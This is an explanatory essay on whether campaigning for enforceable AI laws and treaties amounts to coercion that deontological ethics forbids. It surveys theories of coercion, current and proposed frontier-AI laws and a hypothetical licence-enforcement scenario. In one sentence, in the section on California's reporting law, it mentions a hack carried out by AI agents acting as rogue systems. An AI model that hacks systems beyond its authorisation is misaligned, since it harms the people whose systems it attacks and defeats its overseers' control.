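# Whether lobbying for enforceable AI laws and treaties is coercion that deontology forbids

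## What is the argument that lobbying for AI laws is wrongful coercion?

Deontology is a family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would make the world better. The usual alternative is consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only according to how much good they do. Many deontologists say it is wrong to coerce people even when doing so brings about enough good for a consequentialist to accept it.

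That disagreement bears on campaigns for AI laws. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe ask governments to license the training of large AI systems, cap the computing power that goes into them, and sign treaties against the most dangerous work. Such rules ultimately rest on force. A simple example is a licence law, which forbids training an AI system above a set amount of computation without a licence. Officials enforce it with fines, then by seizing equipment, and finally with prison. An advocate is a private person or group that campaigns for the law but neither makes nor enforces it. If coercing people is wrong even for a good end, does the advocate do wrong by asking for the licence law?

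### Constraints, absolute and otherwise

A deontological constraint is a moral rule against doing a certain kind of act to someone, and it holds even when breaking it would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. On the most familiar versions of the view, a person may not commit one murder even to stop other people from committing five.

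Deontologists disagree about how much must be at stake to override a constraint. An absolute constraint can never be overridden. As an example, McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, cite the traditional Catholic rule against intentionally killing an innocent person. Another example is a juror who will not vote to convict a defendant she knows is innocent, even if the acquittal will start a riot.

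A threshold constraint, as Rawling describes it in *Deontology*, is a ban that holds only until enough is at stake. Taking a neighbour's car without asking is wrong if it saves twenty minutes, and still wrong if it saves three people a whole morning, but most of us would take the car to get a bleeding child to hospital. It is hard to say where the threshold lies. If a thousand lives would justify torturing an innocent person, it is hard to explain why nine hundred would not. On one version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so less would have to be at stake to justify a fine than a shooting.

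A pro tanto wrong is weaker than either. There is a moral reason against the act, but other considerations can outweigh or answer it. Someone who breaks a lunch date to help at a car crash does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. Ordinary benefits always count toward justifying a pro tanto wrong, whereas they count toward justifying a breach of a threshold constraint only when the stakes are very high.

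Much depends on where coercion falls among these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, people usually see it as a pro tanto wrong or a violation of right, but few think it is always unjustified, because no society seems able to function without some authorised use of it.

### Persuasion, force and the state

Coercion is, roughly, getting someone to do or refrain from something by force or a credible threat. Philosophers dispute the exact definition but agree that coercion differs from persuasion. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if an action would be better for someone, that is a good reason to reason or plead with him, but not to compel him. Mill did allow compulsion to stop people from harming others. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, which works through threats,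 such as a robber's demand for money. The licence law would use both, because it would threaten violators with punishment and could ultimately imprison them.

Most people judge coercion by states very differently from coercion by private persons. In a 2013 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, the philosopher Michael Huemer describes a man called Sam who works with a charity that helps his poor nephews and nieces. The charity is short of money, so Sam demands contributions from his neighbours and cages anyone who refuses. Nearly everyone condemns Sam, including people who think the neighbours had a duty to give. Many of the same people approve when a government taxes its citizens to help the poor and jails those who will not pay.

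An engineer who writes to the head of an AI company to argue against a training run is persuading. If he walks into the data centre with a gun and orders the staff to shut the machines down, he is coercing them, and most people would call that a serious crime even if they shared his fears. An inspector who arrives under a licence law and warns that she will impound the chips is coercing them too. Lobbying for such a law seems closer to writing the letter, because the advocate is only trying to persuade legislators and voters. It is suspect because the advocate is persuading them to authorise coercion like the inspector's.

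Legitimacy is the moral right of a state or institution to make rules and enforce them by coercion, and it determines whether the inspector may do what the gunman may not. Political authority is legitimacy together with a duty of subjects to obey a rule because it was made, whatever its content. Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013), a commentary on Huemer's book on the subject, gives an example of an order that creates no such duty. Suppose someone orders you not to slap strangers' crying children on an aeroplane. You should comply, but only because there were already good reasons not to slap them.

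Philosophers use "legitimacy" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts John Rawls, for whom legitimacy is primarily about justifying coercive power, with Joseph Raz, for whom a legitimate authority also creates duties to obey. The argument about lobbying needs only the narrower sense, because it depends on whether officials may use force on an AI company. They might be entitled to do that even if the company had no duty to obey the statute simply because it is a statute. Legitimacy also doesn't make a law good, since a legitimate parliament could pass a foolish licence law and a junta could pass a sound one. One contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* says that justice concerns the content of individual laws, while legitimacy concerns the standing of the institution that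 issues them.

### The argument in four steps

With those terms in hand, the case against the advocate is short:

1. It is wrong to coerce people, even for a good end.
2. An enforceable AI law coerces people.
3. It is wrong to get others to do what one may not do oneself.
4. So it is wrong to lobby for an enforceable AI law.

Huemer defends a closely related argument in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*. Its premises are that coercion is generally wrong, that governments carry out nearly all their laws and policies by coercion, and that governments answer to the same moral standards as private agents. He concludes in favor of a broad libertarianism. According to a writer at Econlib, an economics site, Huemer challenges anyone who dislikes that conclusion to name the premise they reject. The same challenge can fairly be made for the four steps. Each premise sounds like common sense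 at first, but can be read in a way that makes it doubtful.

**Premise 1** is doubtful if it means that coercion is always wrong, which hardly anyone believes. Huemer himself makes exceptions for self-defence, for the defence of innocent third parties and for force to which the person has consented, and he allows the minimum coercion needed to prevent a disaster. Almost everyone accepts that coercion is pro tanto wrong, but if the premise means only that, the argument shows only that there is some reason against lobbying for AI laws, which a good enough reason could outweigh. To show that lobbying is wrong overall, the argument needs coercion to violate a constraint that is either absolute or has a threshold that the risks from AI do not reach.

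The argument also depends on why coercion would break a constraint. One influential school of deontologists holds that the basic wrong is using people, which means taking someone's body, labour or talents as a means to other people's good without consent. Sam uses his neighbours in this sense, but the licence law does not so obviously use an AI developer, because the public would be just as safe from the forbidden training run if the developer had never existed. A deontologist of this school could therefore condemn Sam, and perhaps the tax office, and still hold that a ban does not breach this particular constraint.

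**Premise 2** is hard to deny if "coercion" has its ordinary meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and he wants an international ban on building it. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxation is a gun to the head, because someone who refuses to pay is fined, then jailed, then shot for trying to escape. He grants that his own proposal is "an invocation of force", though he thinks lawful force, unlike unlawful force, is predictable and avoidable. Philosophers dispute whether a threat that someone has a right to make counts as coercion of the sort premise 1 condemns. If it does not, the argument uses "coercion" in a different sense in each premise.

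**Premise 3** is false as it stands. A shopkeeper may not lock a thief in the cellar for six months, but he may call the police even if a court then imprisons the thief for that long, because courts may do things that shopkeepers may not. The argument therefore needs a reason to think officials have no such extra permission, and Huemer's third premise supplies one. Huemer defends a form of philosophical anarchism, the view that no existing state has political authority, so we should judge its acts by the standards that apply to private persons. If he is right, an advocate who asks the state for the licence law is in much the same position as someone who asks a gang to threaten a business rival.

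Even then, premise 3 assumes that asking for a wrong is itself a wrong of the same forbidden kind. Some deontologists deny this because they think constraints cover causing harm but not merely enabling someone else to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver whose family will die unless he takes terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman. On this view, no constraint forbids him to drive them there, though one would forbid him to do the killing. Other deontologists care most about what a person intends, which is less favorable to the advocate, who does intend AI companies to face a threat.

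### A refusal to sign

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to uphold a ban. In a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one commenter gave this argument as their reason for signing none of the letters then circulating that called for a pause. The commenter would not bomb a data centre in Silicon Valley, China or Russia, even if their own government approved and a sound legal framework limited the violence to exactly that. They therefore would not tell their country to do it for them, since they thought the act would be no less bad if someone else carried it out. They compared supporters who ignored this to people who eat meat but refuse to slaughter an animal or to see how it lived.

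The commenter accepted violence in genuine self-defence, as a last resort, and allowed that a police officer who shoots someone may be acting morally. They objected that people stop seeing violence as violence once the person using it wears a uniform. They attributed this concern partly to being German and having spent time in Iran and South Africa, which had left them unable to find legality reassuring in itself. They also thought a treaty without enforcement would be worse than useless, because the most ethical developers would comply while the others moved ahead, so they respected Yudkowsky for being open about the force involved. In their view, anyone who wants an AI treaty to work has already accepted violent enforcement if diplomacy fails, and ought to admit it.

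This version of premise 3 is better than the bare one. The commenter's test is whether one would be willing to do the thing oneself with the state's full permission. The shopkeeper passes, because he would presumably not mind serving as a prison officer. The test also gives different results for different laws. Many people who would never fire a missile at a foreign data centre would be content to work as inspectors who impound unlicensed chips. The commenter's reasoning is therefore a clearer objection to airstrikes than to the licence law, and it extends to the licence law only if one adds O'Rourke's point that all laws are ultimately enforced at gunpoint. Another participant in the LessWrong debates argued that a call for preemptive war deserves far more severe scrutiny than a proposal for an ordinary federal law.

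Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay raised milder forms of the same worry. One replied that lawful and unlawful force both get compliance by threatening punishment, and wanted the argument to distinguish coercion from persuasion instead. Another, who lives in Russia, found it hard to see lawful force as a separate category because he or she was used to laws that everyone breaks and that the authorities enforce when it suits them.

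### Why it matters to people who are not deontologists

Many people in AI safety reason mostly about consequences but keep a few hard rules that they will not break for any expected benefit. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander calls them constraint consequentialists. Some want to help the least irresponsible AI companies win the race to build superhuman AI, while others want to pause or ban the research, and each camp is a little nervous that the other is crossing a moral line. Alexander reports that the worry about the pause camp is mainly that mass politics involves vapid slogans, unsavoury allies and violent followers. Applying his own test, he concludes that neither camp has crossed the line. The coercion argument is more fundamental than the worry he reports, because it would apply even to a courteous campaign with no unsavoury allies.

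Even a one-in-five chance that the argument is sound would matter, given how much it would rule out. It would forbid lobbying for the licence law, for compute control (legal limits on the chips or computing operations used to train or run AI), and for any treaty that its members meant to enforce. It would still allow technical research, public argument and voluntary promises by companies, but these are a small part of what AI policy organisations now work on.

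If the four-step argument is sound, threats against researchers and sabotage of data centres are wrong for the same reason as lobbying. Most advocates find that grouping absurd. When somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, leaders of the movement against superhuman AI begged their followers to stay peaceful, and they saw no tension between that plea and their campaign for a ban. If the argument is right, they must distinguish lobbying from violence on other grounds, such as the amount of harm done or the fact that firebombs do not work. Someone who accepts that petitions and firebombs are morally the same kind of act, but remains sure that petitions are fine, may also wrongly conclude that firebombs are fine.

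## What force would the proposed AI laws and controls involve?

Most enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, provide for fines on companies but not prison for anyone. Some of the proposals that AI safety campaigners care about most go much further. Whether a deontologist should worry about lobbying for a measure may therefore depend on which measure it is and on what officials would do to someone who kept refusing to comply.

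### Reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but are not named in the penalty clause.

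SB 53 does not let officials stop a training run or block a release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The Attorney General would largely be penalising companies for breaking their own promises.

If a company publishes no plan and ignores the Attorney General's letters, the Attorney General can sue. A court can then order the company to pay, and if it refuses, officers can take the money from its bank account. O'Rourke's chain from fine to jail to gunshot usually stops at that seizure, because American courts do not generally jail people over unpaid civil debts. An executive risks arrest only by going further, such as by defying a direct court order or physically blocking the officers.

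The law is also narrow. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover that year's hack by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, calls this gap a mistake. The law probably missed the hack partly because it counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if that causes death or bodily injury.

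New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is somewhat stricter. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

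Another section of the New York law looks more like a licence. A large developer must file a statement identifying itself, its owners and a contact for officials before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, which officials can impose only after notice and a hearing. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a year of these fines would come to less than 0.1% of that revenue. The section also gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous.

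Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Its penalties match New York's, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. California has since adopted its own standards for independent audits, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

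The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, carries much larger fines. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company that provides a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. Even then, the threat is to the company's money and its access to the European market.

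### Bills that would let officials stop a model

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, according to Congress Docket, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki.

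That figure is a minimum, so defying the prohibition for a year would cost at least $365 million, whereas California's $1 million is a maximum. The prohibition applies to any "person", which in American statutes normally covers individuals as well as companies. However, this part of the bill is pre-approval only in a weak sense, because a company would have to take part in the tests before release but would not have to pass them.

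Other proposals would let officials block AI models or shut them down. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader draft law that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators also wanted to involve the federal courts, as Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). A company that defied a judge's order would be in contempt of court,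 which judges can punish with escalating fines and, for executives, jail.

None of these bills was close to passing that month. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, but Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with how to govern advanced AI. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

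Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have instead proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. It would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends it, according to the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. When they announced the plan in March 2026, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version that June.

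The moratorium would apply to developers and landowners, some of whom have no part in training AI. Because it would be triggered by building work, it would apply however safe the intended use was. A builder who carried on would presumably face a court order to stop, and then contempt proceedings if they ignored it. The moratorium is less targeted than a licence but arguably less intrusive, because no inspector would need to look at anyone's code.

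### Chip export controls

People can already go to prison under American law for sending AI chips abroad without permission. Exporters need a licence to ship the most powerful chips to China and a number of other countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation of export rules carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Someone who has never worked for an AI company could be imprisoned, such as a broker who lies about where a shipment is going. Successive administrations have changed which chips need a licence and who can get one, but the criminal penalties are set by the statute and do not change with those rules.

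These export controls are probably the closest existing relative of a licence law for AI training. Under both, a person must get permission before acting and faces prison for knowingly going ahead without it. Export controls, however, leave an American company free to use its chips as it likes at home.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft by MIRI researchers, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 summarizes its fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries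 that join. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The draft allows for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against those who defy it, but most of its text concerns what member governments must do at home. They would have to enforce three limits on training:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
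- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either side can refuse. An international technical body must receive all the code and an estimate of the computing power, with supervised access to the data, before the run starts.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ceiling is 10²³.

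The technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. It could pause a training run if it found the results alarming. In an emergency, its director could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days, which could make a legal run illegal within a day.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is far below what frontier developers use. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither was the largest model of its time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵, and by 2025 there were about 30, according to MIRI. Under the draft, no company could legally train a new general-purpose model with even a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4, though people could keep using existing models. The drafters chose a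 low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation each year.

The lower limits would affect many more people than California's law does. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The draft would therefore affect professors and small companies, but very few hobbyists.

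Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would also have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They could require owners to report their chips, search sales records and use the police to pursue people who hid chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could rely on eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Because keeping the chips outside a declared facility would itself be an offence, an owner who refused to cooperate could lose equipment even if they had never trained a forbidden model.

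The research ban goes further, because a person could break it with very little hardware. It would cover new training methods that significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it, as well as more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many sites. The technical body would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Even a legitimate state might not have the right to forbid this much research.

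Under the draft's definitions, officials would assume that anyone doing unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits was trying to build superintelligence. That could matter a great deal to a deontologist, because force is easier to justify against someone who knowingly endangers everyone than against a graduate student who exceeded the limits by miscounting her operations. The rule would assume the same intent in both cases.

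The agreement would bind governments, so each would need its own statute to bind its citizens. According to MIRI's summary, each government would create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting private industry. That law punishes offenders with prison, and a researcher who repeatedly ignored the ban would presumably face prison eventually too.

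### The licence law, from notice to arrest

The licence law is a made-up statute that falls between the bills in Congress and the MIRI draft. Its limit is 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. A national agency grants the licence if it judges the developer's safety measures adequate. The law does not restrict research or chip possession, and only individuals who knowingly persist in breaking it can go to prison.

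Suppose a company called Northgate starts a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations without applying. Its chief executive, Dana, thinks the law is foolish and intends to ignore it.

1. The agency learns of the run from a whistleblower and writes to Northgate, giving it fourteen days to stop or apply for a licence. Dana throws the letter away.
2. The agency holds a hearing, which Dana skips, and fines Northgate $1 million for every day the run continues.
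3. Northgate does not pay. A judge orders it to stop training and authorises officers to collect the fines from its bank, which hands over the money without asking Dana.
4. The run continues, so the judge issues a warrant. Inspectors arrive at the data centre with armed marshals and impound the chips. The staff step aside and nobody gets hurt, but the marshals would have dragged away anyone who blocked the door.
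5. Dana rents chips through another company and starts again. A prosecutor charges her personally, she ignores the summons, and police arrest her at home. A jury convicts her and she goes to prison. Had she pulled a gun on the officers, they might have shot her.

Dana could have avoided prison at any point before the last step by switching the machines off. She could have avoided any enforcement by applying for a licence at the start, although the agency might have turned her down. Northgate can lose its money and its chips, but it cannot go to prison, so the final threat has to be against Dana. An engineer who resigned when the first letter came would face no penalty.

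This sequence is probably gentler than an effective licence law could be. A large training run may take only a few months, and good lawyers could easily delay the seizure until the model was finished. If the danger lies in the finished model, the agency would need the power to shut down a run at once and hold the hearing afterwards, much as Lieu and Moran's bill would let officials order an emergency shutdown. Officers might then cut the power to a data centre before its owner could argue that the run was below the limit. Anyone who accepts lawful force because people can foresee and avoid it should be less comfortable with a law that allows this.

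Very few companies would behave like Northgate. Most would apply for a licence as soon as the law passed, because their lawyers would have read the penalties, and some would cancel a training run after the agency refused them a licence. Officials would not seize the chips of the companies that cancelled or use physical force on their staff, but those companies would have given up something they wanted to do because officials would otherwise have done so.

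## Is a law backed by penalties coercion in the sense deontology condemns?

Suppose a company called Fairlight wanted to do a large training run but cancelled it when the agency refused it a licence. Most people would say the licence law coerced Fairlight. But on some philosophers' definitions of coercion, a just law coerces nobody, which would undermine the second premise of the argument against the advocate.

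### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" has shaped most later philosophical writing on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his account, in which P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if six conditions hold. Here P is the state, Q is Fairlight, and A is training above the limit without a licence.

1. *P aims to keep Q from choosing A.* The legislature passed the law to stop unlicensed training.
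2. *P communicates a claim to Q.* The statute is public, and Fairlight's lawyers have read it.
3. *The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A.* Fines of $1 million a day, followed by the loss of its chips, would cost Fairlight more than the model is worth.
4. *Q finds the claim credible.* Fairlight saw what happened to Northgate.
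5. *Q does not do A.* Fairlight cancelled the run.
6. *Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make the consequence less likely.* Fairlight wanted to train the model and stopped because of the penalties.

So the law coerced Fairlight. Nozick's account gives odder results for others. Dana defied every threat, so condition 5 fails and the law's threats did not coerce Dana, the only person who went to prison. The marshals who took Northgate's chips did not coerce anyone either, because the account covers threats but not direct force. Condition 6 fails for a lab that had already given up large runs as too dangerous, and condition 3 fails for a company that would rather pay California's $1 million penalty than publish a safety plan.

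Some philosophers avoid part of this problem by calling a threat coercive whether or not it works. That approach seems better for judging an advocate, since Dana's stubbornness can hardly make the lobbying more acceptable.

Nozick also needs a way to tell threats from offers, because he thinks ordinary offers do not coerce. Carrying out a threat would leave someone worse off than some baseline, which could be what normally happens or what ought to happen. In his example, an owner beats his slave every day, then one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick counts it as a threat because the slave would prefer to be treated as he ought to be.

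The licence law has a similar ambiguity. In the law's first year, a fine for unlicensed training departs from what normally happens, but after thirty years such fines are normal. A purely predictive baseline would then imply that the law no longer threatens anyone. That can't be right, because marshals would be just as ready to enforce it.

### Coercion as the use of standing power

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that Nozick's followers pay too much attention to the pressure that people feel. On his account, an agent coerces others by building up or using an advantage in power to constrain what they can do. Handcuffs and prison are therefore central cases of coercion, and threats are another way to use the same power.

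On this account, a law against murder coerces even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway. Anderson also points out that very few people in rich Western countries weigh the pleasure of smoking opium against the risk of jail. The option hardly occurs to them, partly because the state has made it hard to pursue for so long.

Whether a penalty is coercive depends less on its size than on whether people can refuse to pay it. A private club may fine its members more for breaking a rule than a city fines drivers for bad parking, but a member who doesn't care about the club can ignore the fine and leave. A driver who ignores the city's fine faces further penalties until the city collects. By the same reasoning, California's reporting law coerces AI companies even though it sends nobody to prison, because officers can take the money whether or not the company agrees.

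Anderson distinguishes the official from the state. An inspector who does only what her job requires does not herself coerce Northgate, though the state may coerce it through her office. If she offered to overlook the training run in return for shares in the company, she would be using the power of her office for her own ends and would herself be coercing Northgate.

On this account, enforceable laws plainly coerce, but nothing in the definition makes coercion wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, which Anderson also wrote, says that if coercion can be defined without moral terms, it is unclear why it should count as even a pro tanto wrong. It might simply be a very powerful tool that people often abuse and whose use always deserves scrutiny. A deontologist who accepts Anderson's definition therefore needs a separate argument for premise 1, that coercing people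 is wrong.

### Definitions that include the wrong

A robber says "give me the money or I will shoot", and a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Kiener explains that both coerce on a non-moralised account such as Anderson's. On a moralised account, only the robber does, because a threat coerces only if the speaker has no right to do what they threaten.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* gives the most influential moralised account. On this account, a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. William Edmundson applied this to the state. If the state is justified in punishing wrongdoers, its threat to punish them does not propose to leave them worse off than they ought to be, so he concluded that just law is not coercive. Morris (2011) argues similarly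 in *State Coercion and Force* that if a legitimate state has a limited right to tax, imposing the tax is not itself coercive, though threatening people who refuse to pay may be.

Whether the licence law coerces Fairlight would then depend on whether Fairlight has a right to train the model and whether the state has a right to punish it for doing so. This definition makes premise 1 very plausible, because the premise then applies only to threats to do what one has no right to do. But critics of the advocate can no longer establish premise 2, that an enforceable AI law coerces people, just by noting that marshals would enforce it. They would first have to show that the state has no right to send the marshals, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

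A weaker moralised account gives the critics more support. It counts a threat as coercive if the threatened act is of a kind that normally wrongs people, even if it would not wrong anyone in this case. Locking people up normally wrongs them, so the licence law does coerce Dana, and its defenders owe her a justification that they would not owe for a subsidy to safer labs. Wertheimer seems to accept that some coercion is justified in this way. On this account, the critics can show that the law is a pro tanto wrong, but they still need to show that deontology forbids it.

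Some accounts also condemn a threat when the penalty has nothing to do with the demand. A person may report a crime to the police, but may not use the threat of reporting it to make the criminal sign up for a drug trial. A government that threatened Fairlight with a tax audit unless it cancelled its training run would be open to the same objection. The licence law avoids this objection because it penalises the unlicensed training itself.

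Edmundson's conclusion is a little too convenient for advocates. The same state can use the same police to enforce a just law or to drive a minority from its homes, and even mostly just governments pass some bad laws. "Coercion" is a useful word for what these uses of force have in common, and Anderson's definition lets us apply it to all of them while leaving open whether the force is justified.

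### Could AI law do without force?

In *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, Hughes (2013) argues that law does not need coercion. He imagines a society of morally very good people in which a public body publishes property rules and revises them when people object, but nobody enforces them. People follow the rules because everyone needs a single set, and the rules bind even those who would have done better under a different set. Hughes counts this as a legal system. He also notes that the law binds US Supreme Court justices when they decide cases, though they face no penalty for an opinion that doesn't follow it.

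A government can therefore have a right to make a law without having a right to enforce it by coercion. Hughes thinks the right to enforce depends on how far people would comply anyway, what effects enforcement would have, and whether addressing violations is worth setting up a system that will inevitably risk injuring innocent people. So critics who show that it would be wrong to jail Dana have not yet shown that the licence requirement is wrong. They may have shown only that enforcement should stop at fines or seizing the chips.

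Morris agrees that states are not coercive by definition. He thinks their claim to authority comes before their use of force, and that legitimate states should need force much less than other states do. The legal philosopher Ekow Yankah defends the older view that a system unable to compel obedience is hardly law.

An advocate could lobby for a licence law without penalties, but developers willing to comply would want to know that their rivals had stopped too. Morris's notes describe two versions of this problem. If everyone would rather cooperate than be the only one to defect, simply telling people what the others want helps. If many would rather defect while the others cooperate, coercion may be needed to bring everyone in. Competition between AI companies is probably closer to the second version, since a company that kept training while its rivals stopped could gain an enormous lead.

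This also weakens the complaint that legal threats fail to treat people as able to respond to reasons. A company that would happily stop if its rivals did gains a new reason to stop when the state threatens those rivals. But an advocate who wants the penalties is still asking for coercion in Anderson's sense.

### Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, his defence of lawful force, in April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's house. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house early on April 10 and then walked to OpenAI's headquarters. In July a judge set a date for the accused man's preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

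In a well-run country, Yudkowsky argues, people can predict the state's violence and avoid it, and the state means them to. The violence also comes from a short list of sources. An American has to learn the rules of a country, a state, a county and a city, and can then expect to be left alone. Yudkowsky grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it. But he wants Altman to fear force only from those four governments, as before, with the one difference that they now forbid him, like everyone else, to build superintelligence. Someone who throws firebombs adds another source of violence, whose rules Altman can only guess. (Yudkowsky also argues that such attacks would not stop AI.)

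Friedrich Hayek, a theorist of the rule of law, argued similarly in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people who know in advance which acts will lead to coercion, and can avoid those acts, need never be coerced. He compared general rules of this kind to natural obstacles that people plan around. He admitted that taxes and conscription are different, because people can predict them but are not supposed to be able to avoid them. O'Rourke's line about taxes and guns is therefore a better objection to taxes than to a ban, which people can obey by not doing what it prohibits.

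In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law. To succeed, the ruler needs rules that are general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials who apply them as announced.

The licence law does well on Fuller's list. Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training, and they can comply by not starting. The law is less predictable overall, because Fairlight knew what would happen if it trained without a licence but not whether the agency would find its safety measures adequate. MIRI's draft agreement is less predictable still, because the head of its technical body could lower the limits overnight, and a researcher might not know in advance whether a new method would count as a significant advance towards superintelligence.

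Yudkowsky acknowledges that predictable force can still be unjust. His example is a peasant who can avoid violence by handing over two-thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. The Mafia is a harder case for him. A well-run protection racket might charge the same amount every month, leave paying shopkeepers alone, and keep other gangs out of the neighbourhood. Its violence would be predictable, avoidable, and from one known source, but the racket would have no right to the money.

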